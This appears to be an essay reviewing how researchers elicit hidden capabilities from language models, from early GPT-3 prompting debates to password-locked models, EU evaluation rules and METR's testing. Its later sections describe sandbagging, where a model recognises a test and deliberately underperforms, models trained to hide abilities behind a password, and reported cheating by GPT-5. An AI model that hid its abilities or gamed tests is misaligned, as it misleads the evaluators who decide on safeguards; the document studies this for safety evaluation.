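Davis (2022) suspected that GPT-3 was separating ordinary questions from unusual ones, rather than sense from nonsense. He used a similar prompt with a third option, "I don't know", and asked questions that were odd but meaningful. GPT-3 replied "yo be real" when he asked whether any Dutch landscape paintings were within a mile of a hot dog stand. It replied "I don't know" when he asked whether anyone in Minneapolis plays the clarinet, and whether Homer quoted the Gettysburg Address. Of the seven questions it answered, it got five right. Davis concluded from this small sample that GPT-3 did better than chance but was not reliable.

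So a new prompt revealed that GPT-3 could tell a lot of nonsense from sense, which the original prompt had hidden. But the new prompt also caused new mistakes, and the ability was cruder than the first successes suggested.

### Does the person writing the prompt do the work?

The blogger nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, agreed with Gwern that prompting greatly underestimates models' knowledge. A base model imitates people's mistakes too, so a wrong answer is often a plausible continuation of the prompt. But nostalgebraist thought that careful prompting changes what the experiment measures. Someone who rewrites a prompt until it works uses their own knowledge of language and of the task, so the result reflects a combined system of "human + machine".

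*Chain of Thoughtlessness?* is a useful test of this objection. Stechly and colleagues asked models to build a single stack of blocks in a given order, starting with every block on the table. A correct plan only has to pick up the right block each time, working from the bottom up. The 261 problems had 3 to 20 blocks, and the worked examples showed stacks of two or three.

| Prompt | GPT-4 | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
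|---|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 3.8% | 19.1% | 10.0% |
| "Let's think step by step" | 5.0% | 21.0% | 10.3% |
| Stacking examples without reasoning | 8.8% | 18.0% | 15.7% |
| Examples with reasoning, for any arrangement of blocks | 51.3% | 37.1% | 37.1% |
| Examples with reasoning, for single stacks only | 59.3% | 40.6% | 24.5% |

Only prompts in which a person had written out the method produced large gains, and accuracy still fell sharply on taller stacks. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the models were matching patterns in the examples instead of learning a procedure. They rely heavily on the successful prompt being narrow, but the more general method did almost as well on GPT-4 and better on Claude 3 Opus.

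They also tested long arithmetic expressions made of single-digit steps. Every model they checked got all 118 possible single steps right, yet GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy fell as the expressions grew longer. This seems to conflict with Gwern's P^n formula, which predicts no decline if P is 1. But finding the right part of a long expression to simplify is also a step, and the check on isolated arithmetic did not cover it.

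*LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (2025) describes a similar problem with the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers to make 24. Models that had seen worked examples copied their style but often missed the solution, which usually takes some trial and error to find.

The objection is largely right about stacking blocks, where the prompt supplied the method and the models could follow it only for a while. It is wrong about the coin flips, because "let's think step by step" contains no information about coins or parity and still raised GPT-4-Turbo's score from 56% to 96%. One way to judge a successful prompt is therefore to check how much of the solution it contains and whether it still works on larger problems than its author had in mind.

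### Can anything refute "some prompt works"?

A GPT-3 prompt can hold up to 2,048 tokens, each chosen from about 50,000, so the number of possible prompts has more than 9,600 digits. Because no one can try them all, a critic could object that, by Gwern's standard, no negative result could ever show that a language model lacks an ability.

Failed prompts can make the claim improbable, though no number of them can strictly refute it. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability, and that a thorough search would find a working prompt 90% of the time if it did. If the search fails, the probability should drop to about 9%. If the search was one careless prompt with a 20% chance of success, it should drop only to 44%. Gwern's main complaint about critics was that they searched carelessly and reported the result as if the search had been thorough. His slogan does not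 support believing in an ability that nobody has managed to demonstrate.

nostalgebraist suggested going beyond prompts. An experimenter can train the model, or a small addition to it, directly on the task, so that it no longer has to guess what the experimenter wants. He compared this to putting food at the end of a maze. By his account, GPT-3 with solved examples in its prompt did about as well on most of OpenAI's tests as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that researchers had trained on each task. Either GPT-3 could do far more than its prompts revealed, or its size had added surprisingly little, and he thought prompting couldn't settle which. If a model still fails after this kind of training, that is stronger evidence of absence than any number of failed prompts.

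nostalgebraist also doubted whether "ability" is the right word. After reading tens of thousands of samples, he had seen models both succeed and fail at almost anything he might call a skill, with no pattern he could see. A student who gets half of a maths test right probably understands half of the material, but a language model with the same score may be able to solve every problem and fail at random or because of small changes in wording. An ability that appears only with a rare prompt is not much use to someone who needs dependable answers, though once somebody has found the prompt, everyone can use it. nostalgebraist accepted that if one prompt worked on every variation of a task, the model must know how to do it. He published the post as an unfinished draft and no longer endorsed all of it.

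### What would count as absence

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Harding and Sharadin start from a view they think most machine learning researchers hold, that a model can do a task if there are background conditions, such as a prompt and sampling settings, under which it reliably succeeds across many examples. This is close to Gwern's heuristic, but it requires success to be reliable. Without that requirement, a program that picks every token at random would count as able to do anything, because it has some chance of producing any text.

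Harding and Sharadin think even this is too generous. Suppose a prompt tells a model to output 57 whatever the user asks, and the user then asks for 23 + 34. The model gives the correct answer without doing any addition. Harding and Sharadin therefore count only outputs that are best explained as attempts at the task. They call this "trying", without assuming that models have intentions, and suggest a way to check for it. The answer should change if 23 becomes 24, but stay the same if the word "plus" replaces the plus sign. Davis's odd questions were a similar check on the "yo be real" prompt, because they tested whether the model could distinguish nonsense from questions that were merely strange.

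Harding and Sharadin's test procedure uses many questions and several sets of conditions, and discards the outputs that fail this check. The model has the capability if it reliably succeeds in the remaining outputs under at least one set of conditions, and lacks it otherwise. Refusals and irrelevant replies do not count against the model, so the procedure can handle cases like Gwern's uncooperative child. In his parity experiment, GPT-3 split its answers 50:50 regardless of the digits, so the check would class them as non-attempts rather than failed attempts.

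A tester can try only some sets of conditions, but concluding that a model lacks a capability requires a claim about all of them. Harding and Sharadin partly get around this by allowing narrower questions about a particular use of a model. If a customer service tool offers a fixed menu of questions, a tester can try them all, and the 3/n bound then covers everything a customer could do. When anyone can write any prompt, a tester can report only which methods failed and how much effort went into them.

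## From prompting advice to tests of dangerous capabilities

AI companies and government institutes test new models for skills that could do serious harm, such as attacking computer networks or helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model does poorly on these tests, the company may release it with fewer safeguards. A tester who underestimates a model may therefore help a dangerous one reach the public, where somebody else can find the prompt that works. This is a more serious mistake than a critic underestimating GPT-3 in 2020, which led at worst to an unfair article. To avoid it, evaluators put a lot of effort into elicitation, which means getting a model's best performance on a task through better prompts, repeated sampling, tools or further training.

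In *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* (2023), Samuel Bowman, who worked at New York University and Anthropic, used GPT-3 as his example of the problem. He wrote that people discovered its step-by-step reasoning only several months after OpenAI had broadly deployed the model. He knew of no test that could rule out users finding another important ability that the developers had missed. He also warned that some risks may be impossible to control if they are discovered only after release.

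Andy Matuschak gives an even longer delay in his note *Chain-of-thought reasoning*. He counts 19 months from OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 to the discovery, because he dates the discovery to Wei and colleagues. But AI Dungeon players were already using the method in July 2020, so most of those months passed between the discovery and the first careful measurements. Bowman's point still holds, since gamers found the ability, not the company's testers. However, this is one case involving a harmless skill, so it can't tell us how often safety tests miss dangerous ones.

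Bowman considered good results on well-designed tests much more reliable than bad ones, but he also thought that repeated failures in good-faith tests, for example on sentences with negation, pointed to real weaknesses.

### Who cites whom

Bowman cites Gwern's directory in a footnote, as a survey with additional unpublished reports of step-by-step reasoning, but does not cite Gwern's slogan. He uses the work of Kojima and colleagues as his example when he argues that a failed prompt is weak evidence. Matuschak credits Bowman, as well as Wei and colleagues.

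The research on elicitation mostly starts from the academic papers too. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) cites Wei and colleagues for chain-of-thought prompting. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) cites Davidson, Wei, the GPT-3 paper and a 2021 post on list sorting by the pseudonymous writer Janus, but not Gwern. Greenblatt and colleagues count a model as having a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out. This is close to Gwern's view, but they present it as their own informal definition because they knew of no rigorous one.

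A citation connects Gwern's reading list to one influential survey, but there is no visible link between his slogan and current safety testing. He may have influenced people who never cited him. However, anyone who saw the 2022 results could have drawn the same lesson, and software testers had known a version of it for decades.

### How much a test can miss

Davidson and colleagues compare very different ways of improving a finished model by converting each improvement into an equivalent increase in training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model. Suppose a model trained with compute C scores p on a test, and a new prompting method raises the score to p*. They estimate the training compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the method. The "compute-equivalent gain" is C′/C.

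For example, Toolformer is a model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outperformed GPT-3 on several benchmarks even though GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those benchmarks was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold.

| Method | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Cost of each use |
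|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | More than 9 on many benchmarks | None | About 10 times higher |
| Few-shot prompting | More than 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests, and lower elsewhere | None | 5 to 50 times higher |
| Toolformer | More than 20 on facts, mathematics and questions about time | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| A second model picks the best of 100 solutions | More than 26 on a mathematics benchmark | About 0.05% | 200 times higher |
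| LATS, a program that runs the model as an agent | More than 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |

The chain-of-thought figure is close to Gwern's guess that a naive prompt would need a model more than ten times the scale, although the figure measures training compute rather than scale.

These methods are cheap compared with training a new model, and most cost less than 1% as much to add. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of $50 million for the computing cost of training GPT-4, 1% of which is $500,000. Many organisations could therefore have afforded to improve GPT-4 in 2023, though very few could have trained it.

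The estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and had little confidence in any single number. Most of the gains apply to one kind of task, while more training compute tends to help with nearly everything. The gain can also depend on the size of the model, as it does with chain of thought. The method can measure only improvements that somebody has already found. Those improvements give a tester reason to expect more, but the method can't show how much hidden capability a particular model still has.

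### Models that hide a known ability

Greenblatt and colleagues got around this last problem by deliberately building models with a hidden ability. They trained each model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much weaker model. They then tested methods of recovering the hidden performance without the password. Because they could measure what the model could do with the password, they knew how much each method had missed.

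They did this with programming problems, competition mathematics, explanations of bugs in code, and MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. The locked models had about seven billion parameters.

The first method was fine-tuning, or further training, on correct solutions. On tasks with long answers, a single solution was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU required a few hundred solutions, presumably because a multiple-choice answer contains little information. Training on one area of mathematics also recovered performance in the others, often even when each area had its own password. The exception was the bug explanations, which never reached the level the model reached when given the password.

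Poor demonstrations worked less well. When the solutions came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but often stayed far below their real level, however many solutions they were trained on. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous skills after fine-tuning it on the output of an earlier Claude, and that their result weakens the conclusions such a test can support. The abilities that matter most for safety are those that exceed anything the demonstrators can do, and nobody can supply good examples of them.

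The other method was reinforcement learning, which needs a way to recognise right answers but no demonstrations. In one version, a model wrote 640 answers per round for 50 rounds, and after each round the experimenters trained it on the best 64. This recovered most of the programming ability. It worked worse on mathematics when the model was imitating Pythia-1B, which solves so few of those problems that there were hardly any right answers to reward. A model that was locked into producing random tokens did not recover at all.

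These experiments are weak evidence about clever prompts, because Greenblatt and colleagues did not try to protect their models against them. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter and colleagues (2025) compared the methods on ordinary password-locked models and a new type that is harder to unlock. Prompting recovered the hidden ability of both types on multiple-choice questions, but only fine-tuning worked on the harder type for programming. They recommend fine-tuning wherever evaluators have the access to do it.

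Fine-tuning is therefore the better test of whether a model lacks an ability, as nostalgebraist had suggested in 2021, but it is not conclusive. The models in these experiments had recently practised their hidden abilities, so those abilities may have been unusually easy to bring out. A small model that was locked from the start of its training, instead of afterwards, needed two to four times as many demonstrations. With enough training data, fine-tuning can also teach a model a new ability, in which case success doesn't show that the model had it before.

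### What the rules ask for

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) requires much of this from companies that sign it. Signing is voluntary, and companies that do can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its *Safety & Security Chapter* requires developers of the most advanced models to use state-of-the-art elicitation that will "minimise the risk of under-elicitation" and of deception by the model. It lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning, tools and more computing time as examples.

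The code also requires evaluators, at a minimum, to "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario that worries them, and to give the model the tools it is likely to have in normal use. They should have access, where appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, because a model that has learned to refuse a request may still be able to fulfil it. They need money for long and repeated runs, and for engineers who look for software bugs and refusals that lower the score. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

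A negative result under these rules means that good current methods, applied with at least the skill and resources of a plausible attacker, did not bring out the ability. The model may still have it, so the code requires a "safety margin" and lists under-elicitation among the things the margin must cover.

Company practice is harder to determine. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the code's requirements. The practices it found include flexible token limits in hacking tests and scoring that counts a task as solved if any of five attempts is correct. These reduce the chance that a model fails only because it ran out of tokens or had one unlucky attempt.

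METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has helped to spell out what compliance with the code could look like. A framework text on its website calls for "state-of-the-art elicitation techniques to avoid underestimating model capabilities" and for appropriate safety margins. METR (2025) marked up the text to show what derives from the code. Under both the text and the code, a model's failure counts as evidence that it lacks a capability only if the testers tried hard to elicit it and left room for error.

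The British government's AI Security Institute gives more practical detail. In a checklist, it tells researchers to fix obvious failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try every prompting technique that might help, "including chain-of-thought reasoning". AI Dungeon players had shared that technique on 4chan years earlier. The institute treats the more intuitive parts of elicitation as evolving norms, which seems sensible because people are still inventing new prompts.

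### Sandbagging

In the cases so far, a model failed because the tester had not found the right method. But a model could also fail by deliberately underperforming, which researchers call sandbagging. Bowman used the word more loosely, for models that are more likely to endorse common misconceptions when the user seems less educated, which can happen without any plan on the model's part. Safety researchers worry more about a model that recognises a test and holds back. Greenblatt and colleagues compare this to Volkswagen hiding its cars' high emissions. A company could train a model to behave this way, or a model with its own aims could learn to do it.

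Sandbagging undermines the statistics of repeated testing, which rely on the model behaving the same way in the test as it does elsewhere. A model that can tell when it is being tested could fail hundreds of times and then succeed on the first attempt for a real user. More samples would not help, and a better-worded question would help only if it happened to make the test look like ordinary use.

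Fine-tuning is more likely than prompting to reveal a hidden capability because it changes the model instead of relying on its cooperation. But reinforcement learning can't reward good answers that a model never gives. The password-locked models followed a simple rule and didn't resist being unlocked, so success with them doesn't guarantee success with a model that resists.

When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it looked for other evidence. It had AI systems review GPT-5's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about the model. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the review helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and OpenAI's answers made METR more confident in its measurements. The review also found many cases of cheating, which can make a model look more capable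 than it is.

This is more informative than another batch of failed prompts, but it depends on whether OpenAI answered accurately and whether GPT-5's written reasoning is a fair guide to what the model was doing. Written steps can be misleading, and a model that reasons more without text would leave less to review.

### Tests that models no longer fail

A more basic problem is that the strongest models now often pass most of an evaluator's tests. A test that every new model passes can't set an upper limit on what the models can do. To measure time horizons, METR has to know how long each task takes a skilled person. The *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind METR's original measurements took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that by January 2026 even an expanded set had relatively few tasks that the newest models could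 not do.

METR has since added tasks that take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in METR's 20 November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. One reason is that long tasks are expensive to test on people. The LessWrong post *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and probably cost more than a million dollars, excluding the cost of designing the tasks.

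Models do worse on work that calls for judgement. Newsroom America reports that METR asked them to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the results useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures may reflect real limits, but they are also the hardest to check. If a computer can score the answers, an evaluator can sample thousands and keep the best, or use the scores for reinforcement learning. Both methods quickly become too expensive when an expert has to read every answer.

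Some of the remaining failures may be due to small budgets. In *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher*, a post by METR staff about the models of April 2026, joelbkr argues that benchmarks often give AI systems far fewer resources than people. In PaperBench, where the task is to replicate machine learning papers, researchers with doctorates scored about twice as high as the best AI system but had four times as long. WeirdML's machine learning problems would take a person a few hours, or hundreds of dollars of labour, while the models spend a few dollars at most. In PostTrainBench, some models had ten hours to improve another model but stopped after two to four.

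The post gives reasons to expect higher scores, but it doesn't measure them on these three benchmarks. Longer runs in PostTrainBench did have better results, though possibly in part because better models work for longer. The best evidence comes from METR's own RE-Bench, a set of research engineering problems. METR's staff had expected performance to level off as they allowed more attempts, but it kept rising. However, RE-Bench shows the model its score as it works, which makes it easy to pick out the best attempt. Many real tasks don't provide a running score, and the post doesn't establish which kinds of task benefit from a larger budget.

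### When to stop looking

If a better prompt or a bigger budget could always change the result, no model could pass a safety test by failing at a dangerous task. Companies would then have little reason to run the tests, and regulators could not distinguish a harmless model from a dangerous one. Evaluators therefore need to decide in advance how hard to try to get a model to succeed before they accept its failure.

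One option is to stop when more effort no longer helps. joelbkr and colleagues call an AI system's budget "adequate" if it lasts until the system's performance levels off or the system has cost more than a person doing the same task. The second limit is easier to apply, but it is designed for economic comparisons. Someone who wants a biological weapon may be willing to pay far more than a biologist would charge for the same work.

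The EU code calls for evaluators to match what an attacker could do. Suppose a model succeeds at a dangerous task in 1% of attempts. An evaluator who tries ten times has only about a 10% chance of seeing a success, while an attacker who tries a hundred times has a 63% chance. Ten attempts are therefore too few if the evaluator believes an attacker could make a hundred. The attacker also has to recognise the successful attempt, which may be the hardest part when a wrong answer looks as convincing as a right one.

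This rule works best when the evaluator knows who the attacker is and how they will get access. Someone using a model through a company's website can write prompts, but someone who has downloaded the model can also fine-tune it, for as long as they like and with methods that don't exist yet. The rule is less useful when the worry is that the model itself will act against people's wishes, because then there is no outside attacker whose budget the evaluator could match. The code's other minimum, testing the model with the tools it will have in use, is more relevant there.

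A safety margin covers some of what is left. Davidson and colleagues propose introducing protective measures before a model reaches the level of ability believed to be dangerous. By their rough estimates, chain of thought was worth more than nine times a model's training compute, so a margin worth five times would have been too small. The EU code requires only that the margin be "appropriate for the systemic risk", so two companies could run the same test, get the same result and reach different decisions.

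Under the code, the decision to stop is also provisional. Companies have to keep monitoring a model after release and describe the foreseeable conditions under which their case for its safety would no longer hold. A new elicitation method could be one such condition. The company can then restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not copies that people have already downloaded.
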